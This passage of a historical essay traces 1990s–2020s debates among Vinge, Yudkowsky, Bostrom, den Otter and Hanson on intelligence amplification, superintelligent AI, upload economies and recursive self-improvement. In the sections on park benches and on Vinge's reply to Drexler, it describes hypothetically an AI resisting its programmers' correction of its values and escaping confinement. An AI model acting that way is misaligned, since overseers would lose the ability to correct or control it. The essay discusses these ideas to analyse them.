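In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a "much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI. His reasoning was that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a mind, so people who work on IA can improve something that works, while AI researchers must first figure out what people are and then build machines with all the same qualities. He thought IA was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing, because every better way to find or share information makes people a little more capable. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test.

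Vinge suggested projects that an ordinary computer science department could start at once. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a computer. Programmers could write software that made a group of people more effective than its members, and treat the group as a single organism. Connecting computers directly to brains would be harder. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast connection alongside the brain's existing paths would be harder still, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow up around the electronics. Progress has been slow. In 2024 the first patient of Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company,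 controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second.

Vinge had hoped to find that IA was also safer than building AI, but admitted that he couldn't. He wrote that enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because millions of years of evolution have led people to see competition as deadly. Much of that deadliness may be unnecessary in a modern society, where losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises, but an enhanced person would still have the old instincts. A mind built from scratch might be more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

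This compares people at their worst with machines at their best. Evolution also gave people affection and a sense of fairness, and a mind built from scratch would lack those too unless someone put them in. Vinge thought the most anyone could ask for was that humans become their own successors and that some knowledge of their roots temper whatever injustice followed.

In January 2000 den Otter told Yudkowsky that neurohacking (improving the brain with surgery, drugs or implants) might beat both AI and nanotechnology "if given proper attention". He called AI a relatively easy way out, with a "strong element of defeatism" in it. For the sake of discussion he accepted a 50% chance that superintelligent AIs would let people live, though he thought the real chance was much lower. He put the chance of paradise at only 25%, since the machines could still kill the survivors, torture them or strand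 them in some backwater simulation.

The charge of defeatism is accurate, since someone who builds an AI and hopes for the best has given up control, which den Otter wanted more than anything. But that doesn't make neurohacking any faster. If AI really was the easy way out, somebody would probably build one while the neurohackers were still operating on chimpanzees.

### Algernon's Law

Yudkowsky had already written a guide to neurohacking, *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He announced it in November 1996, in the same message as his page about the Singularity. The guide begins with a warning: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named the warning after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last.

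The reasoning is that if a single mutation could make people much smarter without a drawback, it would probably have happened already and spread to everyone, because its carriers would have had more descendants. There has been enough time for this, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. According to a standard formula in population genetics, a mutation that gives its carriers a 1% advantage takes about 2,000 generations, or roughly 50,000 years, to spread through a population of 10,000. If people still lack some simple improvement, it probably has a drawback, such as a greater need for food, harder births or a higher risk of insanity.

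Yudkowsky didn't think the law made enhancement impossible. He compared it to Murphy's law, saying that engineers still build bridges but build them better because of it. Some drawbacks may no longer matter, since food is easier to get than it was on the savannah. Surgeons could also combine several changes that are each harmful alone but useful together, which evolution would need eons to do. And a change that is bad for someone's genes may be good for the person. Yudkowsky wanted to concentrate on one task for the rest of his life without burning out, and did not care how many children he had.

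He proposed creating "Specialists", people with one extraordinary ability and several weak ones. "Paul gets more neurons, Peter gets less," he wrote. He guessed that particular emotions had evolved to call up particular abilities. Frustration might help people design things, for example, and despair might help them work out why something keeps failing. A surgeon would find the place in the brain that produces the emotion and stimulate it continuously, preferably in childhood, so that the matching ability took over nearby cells that had served other abilities. Chimpanzees would have the surgery first. If they were still healthy after a year, children would have it too, with informed consent from both the children and their parents.

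Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could predict the side effects. He saw nothing wrong with a few blind spots as long as the Specialist was happy. But he also thought that negative emotions tended to bring out the more powerful abilities, so the most useful Specialists might be those who spent their childhoods in artificial despair. It is also hard to see how a child could give informed consent to an operation whose effects even the surgeon couldn't foresee.

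The law covers only changes that are both simple and large. It doesn't rule out combining hundreds of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect, and it barely applies to a better computer on someone's desk. It is a good reason to distrust claims that a pill can make someone a genius, but it doesn't show that AI is easier than IA.

### Racing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's case for AI depended mostly on when he expected each technology to arrive. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gives a longer list of dates than the one he had sent den Otter, and moves nanotechnology five years earlier. He estimated each date on the assumption that none of the other technologies would arrive first and help.

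| Technology | Expected |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | About 2010, or earlier |
| Adults with brains altered to make them more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that join mind and computer | 2020 |
| People enhanced as children start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

These dates partly support den Otter, because the first neurohackers arrive five years before AI. But the neurohackers would still come too late to avert the nanotechnological war that Yudkowsky feared. He thought something had to arrive before 2010, so the choice depended on which technology people could speed up. AI needed only programmers and computers, which were easy to buy. He therefore aimed to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He told people who preferred a Singularity through uploading not to sabotage AI projects, because infighting would delay both and make the war more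 likely.

No such nanotechnology arrived, so the deadline that had ruled out IA was wrong. His ranking of the technologies has been more accurate. In December 2026, AI can do much of the work of software engineers, while no implant or headband makes healthy people noticeably smarter.

### "What matters is that the intelligence exist"

A fast route to superintelligence is useful only if the superintelligence does something good. As a teenager, Yudkowsky was sure it would. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, which intelligence obviously helped him do. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that one of his arguments was to try explaining the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do best by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat.) He concluded that superintelligence would necessarily imply "supermorality".

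In 1997 he tried to prove that building a superintelligence was right even for people who doubted this. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs the argument in order to criticize it:

1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth zero, so nothing anyone does makes a difference and this case drops out of the calculation.
3. If it does, people have failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy, so they need a superintelligence to find it for them.
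4. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do.

Suppose *p* is the probability that life has a meaning and *G* is how much better the world becomes if a superintelligence finds that meaning and acts on it. The expected gain from building one is

*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × 0,

which is positive however small *p* is. But the superintelligence might know what is right and do something else. If it acts rightly with probability *q* and otherwise causes a loss *L*, the expected gain is

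*p* × (*q* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *L*).

Yudkowsky was right that *p* doesn't affect whether this is positive, but *q* does. If the loss is as large as the gain, *q* has to be more than one half. If the loss is nine times as large, *q* has to be more than 90%. His argument works only because he took *q* to be 1, assuming without noticing that any mind that worked out what it should do would do it.

By the following year Yudkowsky was less sure that a moral superintelligence would keep people alive, but this hardly affected his plans. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he wrote that humanity was certain to die within a billion years anyway, and asked whether it would be so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater" (Yudkowsky, 1998). He said his dedication to the Singularity stayed about the same whether he put the chances of a good outcome at 0% or 90%. That December another member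 of the list ranked themselves first, the people they cared about most second, and the Singularity third. Yudkowsky put the Singularity first and answered, "What matters is that the intelligence exist. After that, I've handed over the responsibility."

### Park benches

Bostrom disagreed, pointing out in an exchange that Yudkowsky (1998) quotes that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. Intelligence might let a mind recognize what is good, but whether the mind acts on that knowledge depends on what it wants. He therefore proposed building strong moral drives into any superintelligence, along with a moral system that placed a high value on human survival.

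He had gone further in his comment for Hanson's 1998 debate, where he argued that a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values. He thought it was a mistake to expect it to revolt and adopt a worthier purpose once it became clever enough. People may do that, but a machine need not have a human psychology. He could imagine a superintelligence whose only aim was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he found it hard to see why anyone would build such a thing.

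A mind has a reason to keep its values, because it has to use its present values to decide whether to change them. A machine that wants benches can foresee that if it comes to care about something else, there will be fewer benches. That is bad by its own standards, so it will leave its values alone. Making it smarter only helps it foresee this more clearly. If its programmers gave it the wrong values, it would have the same reason to stop them from correcting the mistake.

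Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if two of the built-in values conflicted, or if the programmers defined "human" too rigidly. An AI that had to preserve humans might forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and keep them alive and screaming for longer than the age of the universe. He gave built-in constraints a 1% chance of leading to paradise. Even then, he argued, someone would have to ban the enhancement of people or put the same constraints on them. He thought lasting constraints on people would be a hundred times less likely to succeed, lowering the chance to one in ten thousand. He thought programmers should make the AI look for correct answers, so that its early errors would cancel out instead of growing.

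He was right that a short list of values could go horribly wrong, but his own design has the same problem. Somebody would have to build in the wish for correct answers and a standard for what makes a moral answer correct. If that standard was wrong, a cleverer AI would only follow it more efficiently.

Vinge had doubted in 1993 that people could control a superintelligence. Drexler thought they could confine one and safely use its results. Vinge replied that a mind running a million times faster than its jailers would surely find a way out, since it would have about 2,700 years to think for each of their days. He also expected that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's approach, but it applies only to rules that hold a machine back from what it wants,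 because a machine that wants people to survive loses nothing by protecting them.

Bostrom's argument also implies an advantage of enhancement that Vinge overlooked. An enhanced person already has values, so nobody has to write them down, though the enhancement might change them.

### No ethics, please

Yudkowsky wanted people who would do something about the Singularity. Mark Potts, an Extropian who called himself Mark Plus, had coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the idea. By 1999 it meant someone who worked to bring the Singularity about. That April, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a mailing list for Singularitarians in *LIST: Singularitarians*. He complained that the Extropians discussed too little that was practical and had too few resources to carry anything out. Members needed his approval. He thought the movement had plenty of brains but not enough money,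 so he was prepared to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

The list's rules banned debate about ethics and about whether a future was desirable in principle. Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but they had to go back to the Extropian list to discuss such questions properly. This kept discussion practical, but it also meant that the people who most wanted to build a superintelligence would plan it where they couldn't debate its goals at length.

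*The Plan to Singularity* called for volunteers to write the core of an AI as free software and for companies to build an industry on top of it. Yudkowsky proposed starting with an AI that helped programmers, rather than one that replaced human experts, which AI companies had often promised and failed to build. He thought programmers needed the help because people have no part of the brain devoted to code, and he compared them to blind painters. As the software improved, it would help to write its own successors, until the Singularitarians could run the final version on rented supercomputers. He thought that about $100,000 would be enough to start. If governments passed laws that hindered the project, it could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

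He was right that programming would suit AI. Programmers were among the first professionals to rely on it heavily. But he expected to build AI through brilliant design, feature by feature, and thought a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would never be enough. The systems that succeeded owe much more to hardware and training data than he expected.

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit to fund the work, followed in July 2000. Yudkowsky soon thought that a small private team could write a seed AI without an industry behind it, and marked much of the plan as obsolete. In a preface to *The Singularitarian Principles* dated January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) expected the last years before the Singularity to be "a madhouse", with a personal AI on every computer and programmers openly discussing how to create a superintelligence.

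### The Sysop

Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to become the Sysop, the guardian he had proposed to den Otter, and to control the technologies that people could use to destroy the world. He presented the idea at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who heard him there, reports an audience of five.

In September 2000 the Extropians compared the Sysop with the Earthweb, from a novel by Marc Stiegler in which people around the world pool their knowledge through the internet to defend the planet. The Earthweb is a form of intelligence amplification (IA), close to Vinge's idea of a network that wakes up together with its users. Yudkowsky thought it impressive by human standards but no more stable than the human species. He thought it might be useful on the way to a Sysop, but after that he would not "bet the planet"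 on people using their new powers intelligently. A well-built Sysop, in his view, would be too smart to make certain mistakes.

Calling the AI "well-built" assumes that the hardest part is done. Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, asked how anyone could predict what the AI's core would become as it grew by many orders of magnitude, and guarantee that it would still follow its constraints. He complained that instead of dying of a thousand cuts, people would "vanish in the maw of the Behemoth". People could notice some of an Earthweb's many mistakes and change course, but they could not do so with a faulty Sysop, as den Otter had objected.

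### "I knew I had to stop"

Yudkowsky soon began to take this worry seriously. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he tried to work out how to design an AI with benevolent goals. He still saw this as a precaution, because he wasn't convinced that a superintelligence could have a pointless goal.

Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002 while writing a science-fiction story. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that the story had a device that forced a chosen outcome to happen without thinking. This gave him a third example to set beside human intelligence and natural selection. All three narrow the future to a small range of possibilities, which need not be good. He concluded, as in Bostrom's example of the park benches, that an AI with the right machinery would steer the future toward whatever goal its programmers had put in.

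He then looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997 and realized that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". To the extent that the design made sense at all, the AI would have filled the universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. Its goal was to prepare for a purpose it had not yet discovered, so it would have gone on preparing forever. He asked himself how he had missed something so obvious "for six damned years".

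In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote of that moment, "I knew I had to stop." He had justified his hurry by arguing that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. He now saw that he was "not being graded on a curve" and that even the most careful project in the world could kill everyone if it wasn't careful enough. This is also a good answer to den Otter, who had compared his chances with his rivals' and paid less attention to whether becoming a Power would leave anything of him that he cared about.

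He didn't go back to neurohacking. In a December 2002 message, which a reader quoted below the same essay, he wrote that he would like to see organizations work on human enhancement and would gladly give them his ideas. But he said they would need at least a hundred million dollars a year and a way around the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration, and that computers kept getting faster in the meantime. His institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on how to give an AI safe goals.

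For years Yudkowsky saw little point in trying to stop AI by law. In a 2016 interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he doubted that any reasonable law could delay it for very long on a planet full of computers. By 2023 he was calling for a worldwide moratorium. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an international ban on building superintelligence, with inspectors to monitor anyone who owns more than a handful of the most powerful chips. He has also suggested using the time gained to make people smarter and give them a better chance of solving the problem, an approach he gave up in the 1990s because he thought there was no time for it.

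### Keeping up with the machines

Some of the people who build AI now argue for merging with it. Musk started Neuralink in 2016 partly so that people could keep up with AI. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that a merger of people and machines was probably the best case, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which works on connecting brains to computers. Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to link people's brains to the cloud in the 2030s. Their reasoning is close to den Otter's, except that they expect to share power with AI instead of gaining it first.

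When a person and a computer work together, only the computer keeps getting faster. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, of which the computer works for 90 and the human for 10. If the computer becomes a thousand times faster, the job still takes slightly more than 10 minutes, nearly all of it for the human's share. A computer that could do the whole job alone would need six seconds. An implant might help the person communicate faster, but it would not make their neurons work a thousand times faster. Vinge had warned that competition would favor machines without rules to slow them down, and it favors machines that work without human partners for the same reason.

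Garry Kasparov played a chess match with a computer as his partner in 1998, five years after Vinge proposed such teams. For some years a person and a program together could beat a program alone, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little.

A person could still be useful by deciding what the machine should aim for, even if they didn't make it any faster. But they would need a machine that reliably did what they wanted, and anyone who can build one has already solved the problem that merging was supposed to avoid. If the machine had goals of its own, a direct connection to the person's brain would mostly give it a better way to manipulate them.

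Enhancing people's own brains avoids this difficulty but takes much longer. Some people who worry about AI want parents to be able to choose or edit embryos for intelligence, by combining many genetic variants of small effect. But a child born in 2027 won't turn twenty until 2047, and AI is improving from month to month. Such children can help only if someone first slows AI down a great deal, which is why Yudkowsky's hopes for smarter people depend on his ban.

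## What would become of early uploads in an economy full of copies?

Den Otter and Yudkowsky argued about who would have power after the first upload, but said much less about how an upload would pay for its electricity. Robin Hanson had already tried to work this out in "If Uploads Come First", which *Extropy* published in 1994. In his scenario, there are soon billions of uploads, most of them copies of a few people. They work for a living, and none of them becomes a Power.

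### Porting the brain

After nine years in AI research, Hanson thought that designing an intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face. If so, computers would match the brain's power long before anyone could program them to think. In the meantime, scientists might learn enough about small parts of the brain, such as single cells, to upload someone. Hanson compared uploading to porting software. A programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without understanding what it does.

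His argument depended on AI being hard to build, for two reasons. Without AI, human work stays valuable, so a company can make money by creating an upload. And if nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, uploads will have roughly the same motives and abilities as people, so an economist can say something about how they will behave.

Early uploads could start with crude eyes and fingers, enough to write novels or do mathematics. Hanson expected a sharp transition on the day it became profitable to pay for someone's upload.

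### The contract lawyer

Suppose someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with nothing. Hanson thought she might agree if the copy could expect a life worth living, which would depend on whether its wages covered its hardware, power and other needs. If its wages more than covered these, the copy could even start life in debt for its own brain and body and gradually repay it.

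The copy is already a trained lawyer, so nobody has to raise it or send it to law school. As long as it earns more than its minimum, it has the same reason to make another copy as the original had. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wages. The copying stops when wages reach the lowest income that any capable upload will accept. Even if most lawyers refused to copy themselves, a few willing ones could fill the whole market unless they conspired to keep wages up. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman.

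Other trades would be safe only for a while, because someone would lend a copy the money to learn any job that paid enough to cover the cost of training. Hanson expected programmers to lose their jobs before janitors, because early uploads would lack good bodies.

Few people today would work for a bare living, but uploads of those few would multiply the most. Lenders would seek them out because they would be the most likely to repay. Hanson argued that evolution would again become a powerful force in human history, because uploads could reproduce as fast as factories built computers, and each copy would start with exactly the values of its original.

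He expected this selection to change how uploads felt about death. Sometimes making a copy would be a good gamble even though the copy would probably run out of money and lose its body. Uploads who saw that as like forgetting a party after drinking too much would take this gamble more often than those who saw it as dying. Raising children would rarely pay. But he didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Those who made copies just for company would do badly in the long run, as would those who were reluctant to copy themselves. The most successful would keep only the leisure that made them more productive.

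### From $100,000 to $10,000

Hanson claimed that wages would collapse while total wealth rose. An invented economy shows how both can happen. It has 1,000 workers who each earn $100,000 a year, and the owners of its land, buildings and machines earn $100 million a year in total, the same as the workers. Output grows with the square root of the number of workers, so quadrupling the workers doubles output. Half of all income always goes to wages. An upload works as well as a person and costs $10,000 a year to run, including its loan repayments.

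| Workers, including copies | Yearly wage | Income from capital | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 4,000 | $50,000 | $200 million | $400 million |
| 25,000 | $20,000 | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $1 billion | $2 billion |

With 25,000 workers, a copy still earns twice what it costs to run, so making another is profitable. With 100,000, the wage equals the running cost and the copying stops. The 99,000 copies then spend everything they earn on their running costs. The wages of the 1,000 original workers have fallen by 90%, and the owners of capital receive ten times as much as before.

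Running costs could be much lower than this. Hanson described an upload 7 millimeters tall that would use 16 watts and think and move about 260 times as fast as a person. Nobody has built the nanomechanical computer it would need in its skull. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $21 a year, or 8 cents for each year it experienced. Even with the added costs of space, cooling and the computer itself, such a worker might accept wages that no ordinary person could live on.

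### What going first is worth

Someone who uploads early might hope to profit from high wages before the copies arrive, from having many copies of themselves, or from owning capital. Of these, Hanson's argument best supports owning capital.

The high wages wouldn't last. If the economy above starts with ten copies and their number doubles every month, wages fall to the running cost in a little over 13 months. An upload who worked the whole time would save about $60,000, less than a human worker used to earn in a year. Hanson thought a family of copies might do better by limiting its numbers and charging well above its running costs, as software companies do, to earn back the cost of its training. But this would work only as long as no other family did the job as well.

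Being early matters much more for the number of copies. The first uploads would have the most experience and a record that lenders could check. Hanson thought that if creating an upload was expensive and copying one was cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. This wouldn't make any of the copies rich, so it would be a gain only for people who want more of themselves to exist, much as parents want children even though children cost money. Den Otter would have gained nothing, because he wanted his own experience to continue and had no use for a scanned duplicate.

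Copying is also dangerous for the person being copied. A thief who got hold of one copy could make millions more and torture them into working. Hanson imagined that uploads might prefer to live in physical bodies, with skulls that would destroy themselves if anyone broke in.

Capital is different because its owners gain from everyone else's copies. In the example, a worker who owns a tenth of an equal share of the capital earns $100,000 in wages and $10,000 from investments before the uploads. Afterward, the worker earns $10,000 in wages and $100,000 from investments, so the total is the same. Anyone who owns more than that has a higher income than before, without having to upload first, or at all. According to Hanson, such people could stop working and still get richer, and they could become effectively immortal by uploading and refusing to make copies.

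He therefore advised his readers to buy mutual funds and real estate, to look for ways to sell part of their future wages, and to save more if they could do neither. He told people who wanted many copies of themselves to think about how to be among the first uploads. He suggested that those with cryonics contracts give explicit permission for uploading, since scientists might find it legally easier to experiment on frozen brains than on living ones. Den Otter also told people to get rich, but he wanted them to spend the money on winning the race.

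Owning capital helps only if the uploads respect property. Hanson answered this worry by asking why short people don't kill all the tall people. They know that another group, such as blond people, might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He concluded that uploads should live and work among ordinary people, and borrow and lend through the same institutions, so they would have their own reasons to protect those institutions. This is plausible for uploads who think at human speed, but less so for uploads who think hundreds of times faster and may have little to do with ordinary people.

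### Accept them, or at worst tax them

Hanson expected voters who already resented competition from foreign workers to be much angrier about machines with strange values that worked for less. He wanted politicians to allow uploading and copying anyway, because the increase in total wealth could make almost everyone better off. If politicians had to intervene, he thought they should tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose.

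In the example, a yearly tax of $2,000 per copy would stop the copying at about 69,000 workers. It would raise $137 million, or $137,000 for each of the thousand original workers, who used to earn $100,000. Output would rise to a little over eight times its old level, compared with ten times without the tax and no increase under a ban on copying. Hanson acknowledged that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

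He opposed delaying uploading because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The first uploads would then be cheaper to copy and could run faster, which would give them a bigger lead over latecomers and make the change more sudden. He also opposed banishing uploads to space, the seas or "the attic", because segregated groups are the ones that fight. For the same reason, he warned against very heavy taxes and treating uploads as property.

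He also pointed out that a ban would fail without a world government, since some country would allow uploading, and people could do it secretly even if none did. His tax has a similar problem, because an upload can move to another country over a data line, and lenders would prefer countries without the tax.

Governments might instead give every upload a right to a decent income. If the law in the example required $20,000 a year, the copying would stop at 25,000 workers. Owners of capital would get $500 million instead of $1 billion, and the uploads would keep about $240 million after running costs. The economy would be poorer than without the law, though still far richer than before uploading. Whether the law makes things worse depends on how much good there is in 75,000 additional lives at the lowest wage anyone will accept. Hanson thought such lives were worth having because the uploads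 themselves would choose them.

### *The Age of Em*

Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. He kept the assumption that emulations, or "ems", arrive before other human-level AI and added a lot of detail about their cities, jobs and families. Most ems in the book are copies of fewer than a thousand people, and the copies of each person form a clan. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. Many are created for a single task that takes a few hours, and then end or retire. Ordinary humans have all retired and live on their investments.

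The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so slowing from about a thousand times human speed to human speed cuts the cost to about a thousandth. An early upload with a little money saved could therefore live on those savings for a very long time, though the working ems would hardly notice the slower upload.

In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expected ems "sometime in the next century". His book gives its analysis at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future, and at least 30% if its main assumptions hold.

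The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), accepted its technology for the sake of argument but wrote that the reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". He objected that Hanson claimed to take no side on whether ems are conscious, but wrote as though they were as human as anyone else. In a shorter piece for Econlib, Caplan estimated that about 2% of the book was about biological humans, and thought a really neutral author would have given them half of it.

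Caplan also thought that employers would copy the most robot-like people, so that ems would hardly differ from AI. Choosing a thousand people out of eight billion means taking one in eight million, so employers could pick very unusual people. Hanson had argued in 1994 that ordinary people's values are varied and flexible enough to supply what employers want without drugs or torture. This makes it less likely that anyone would have to damage a mind to make it useful, but it doesn't answer Caplan, because selection alone could produce the workers he described. The Extropians rejected limits that outsiders imposed, so they were not obvious candidates for copying.

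The two economists agreed that humans would do well. When Hanson wrote that people feared no longer being at the center of the action, Caplan asked in another Econlib post whether anyone feels sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble the cars themselves. Hanson claimed more cautiously that biological humans could "for a while own most of the em world". He thought the age of em might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. An em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience that as one or two thousand years, and very few families have kept a fortune for that long.

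Redesigned minds might replace early uploads. Hanson wrote that the upload era would end when people learned to modify brains substantially, merge copies, or build AI that could compete with uploads on cost. Anyone who expects this to happen quickly can accept his economics and still doubt that they matter much, because the first uploads would soon be as obsolete as the workers they had displaced. Hanson replied that the era could still seem long to fast uploads, who would write its history.

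### If AI comes first

The most common objection to the book is that AI will arrive before ems. Hanson used to think this unlikely. He had asked researchers with at least twenty years in their part of AI how much of the distance to human abilities they had covered in that time. They typically said 5 to 10%, which implies two to four centuries for the whole distance. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. After language models such as GPT-3 appeared, he guessed in *When Will Computers Be Smarter Than Humans* that emulation was "a bit more likely" than such models to reach human level first.

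He also argued that ems could succeed even if computers had already taken most jobs. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he attributed much of the computers' advantage to their hardware, which keeps improving while the brain's doesn't. Ems would run on the same hardware and might win back many of the jobs humans had lost. He also thought programmers would need a long time to match the brain at what it does best, because brain software is highly integrated, while ordinary software consists of separate modules that age badly. He dismissed as "pretty crazy" the idea that one team would suddenly find the key to general intelligence. For these reasons, he raised his estimate of the chance that his book would be a useful guide, from 5% to 80%.

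The 80% figure is less bold than it looks, because he defined the period it covers as starting once ems are as cheap as the median human worker. It is little guide to whether ems will become that cheap before AI can do everything they can. Today's AI also doesn't fit his picture of software. A single large network, trained on enormous amounts of text, can write programs, argue about law and translate without a separate module for each task. This didn't require a sudden discovery by any single team.

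In a 2026 interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson said he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the future in his book would be delayed longer than he had hoped. He still saw a "substantial chance" that ems would be the first human-level AI, and said the book was worth writing even if that future had only a 1% chance. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* (2026) gives emulation a much smaller role. It concludes that investing in emulation now is probably not cost-effective, because it would help mainly if a worldwide moratorium on AI gave the technology time to mature.

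Hanson's argument about wages doesn't depend on the copies being uploads. Dourado summarizes it in *The behavioral economics of strong AI* by saying that a worker can earn only what it costs to rent a machine that does the same job, so anyone without capital ends up at subsistence. Hanson makes the same prediction about AI in *AI is Acceleration*, and adds that subsistence for an AI is well below subsistence for a human. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he had already recommended the same precautions whether AI or uploads came first. In the Info-Tech interview he again recommended a diversified portfolio, citing rural landowners who kept their land during the Industrial Revolution when they could have bought shares in the factories.

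Most people, however, own little besides their ability to work. Hanson proposed insurance for them in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*. A bank would split each share of an index fund into two claims. One pays out the share if automation suddenly takes most jobs before a certain date, and the other pays it out if that doesn't happen. Workers would buy the first and investors the second. Together the two claims are always worth one share, so the bank takes no risk. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but at a fair price that replaces only one year's wages. Replacing twenty years' wages, or $600,000, would cost about $6,000 a year. Workers could insure for less if investments paid much higher returns afterward, as Hanson expects.

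An upload who arrived after AI would need savings too, because simulating a brain's tissue may take much more computing than doing the brain's job. If an AI does a lawyer's work for $1,000 a year and an upload needs ten times the computing, the upload costs $10,000 a year to run but can earn only $1,000 as a lawyer. It could support itself only by doing work the AI did badly, or by serving customers who would pay extra for a mind that had once been human.

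## Would smarter minds improve themselves ever faster?

Hanson's economy of copies would last only until somebody learned to redesign minds. Yudkowsky thought improvements would then come faster and faster, because a mind that can rewrite its own program also becomes better at rewriting it. Several people who discussed Vinge's Singularity in September 1998 doubted this. They mostly agreed that machines would one day be as intelligent as people, but thought that each improvement after that might be harder to find than the last.

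### The easy improvements come first

In his comment for the debate, Hanson described an engineer who works to become 1% smarter and then does all mental work 1% faster. If each further 1% takes the same amount of work, each step takes slightly less time than the last. If the first step takes a month, the infinitely many steps after it take another 100 months in total, so the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in less than nine years.

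Hanson objected that the work would get harder, because sensible people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so extra years of schooling eventually add less, even though students also learn how to learn. Factory workers get faster with practice, but they improve more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet chips kept improving at the same rate because they had also become harder to design.

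Chip design is the best of these examples because better chips help people design better chips, whereas students and factory workers can't rebuild their own brains and so were always going to level off. Damien Sullivan described this loop in one of the discussion posts by Finney and colleagues. Engineers use today's chip to lay out and simulate the next one, which then helps them design the one after that, and Sullivan doubted that anyone could design a modern chip without its predecessors. He expected this to continue with better tools, but growth had so far been exponential and he saw no reason for it to become explosive.

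Later that month Hanson restated the objection for a machine. Yudkowsky quoted the passage and welcomed it as the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. Hanson's example was an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes it 10% better. The AI gets through the ideas faster as it improves, but it tries the most promising ones first, so later ones fail more often, and those that work take more effort to carry out. Its progress speeds up only if its abilities grow faster than the difficulty of improving further.

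### Why haven't people done it already?

More was sure that human-level AI would come, but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He found it curious that most of Vinge's audiences doubted the first and accepted the second. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and have not yet used it to produce a higher level. He saw no reason why human-level AIs should do better. They might think faster, but a community of people can also get through a lot of thinking by dividing it up. Without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, More expected the step to superintelligence to take years, decades or even centuries. He granted that a superintelligence should find the next step easier.

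The scientists' failure is weaker evidence than it seems. In 1998 cognitive science was about forty years old. If AIs thought a thousand times faster than people, they could do forty years of thinking in two weeks. They would still have to wait for experiments, but an AI can copy itself, change one part of the copy, see what happens and undo the change, which no cognitive scientist can do with a brain.

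In "Singularity Analysis", Yudkowsky called More's objection the best anyone had raised. His answer used three quantities: power, which is raw computing speed; efficiency, which is how much intelligence a program gets out of that power; and intelligence itself. A more intelligent program can improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent, while its power stays about the same in the short run. The program gets stuck if these gains in intelligence shrink, but if each leads to another at least as large, it has passed what Yudkowsky called the Transcend Point.

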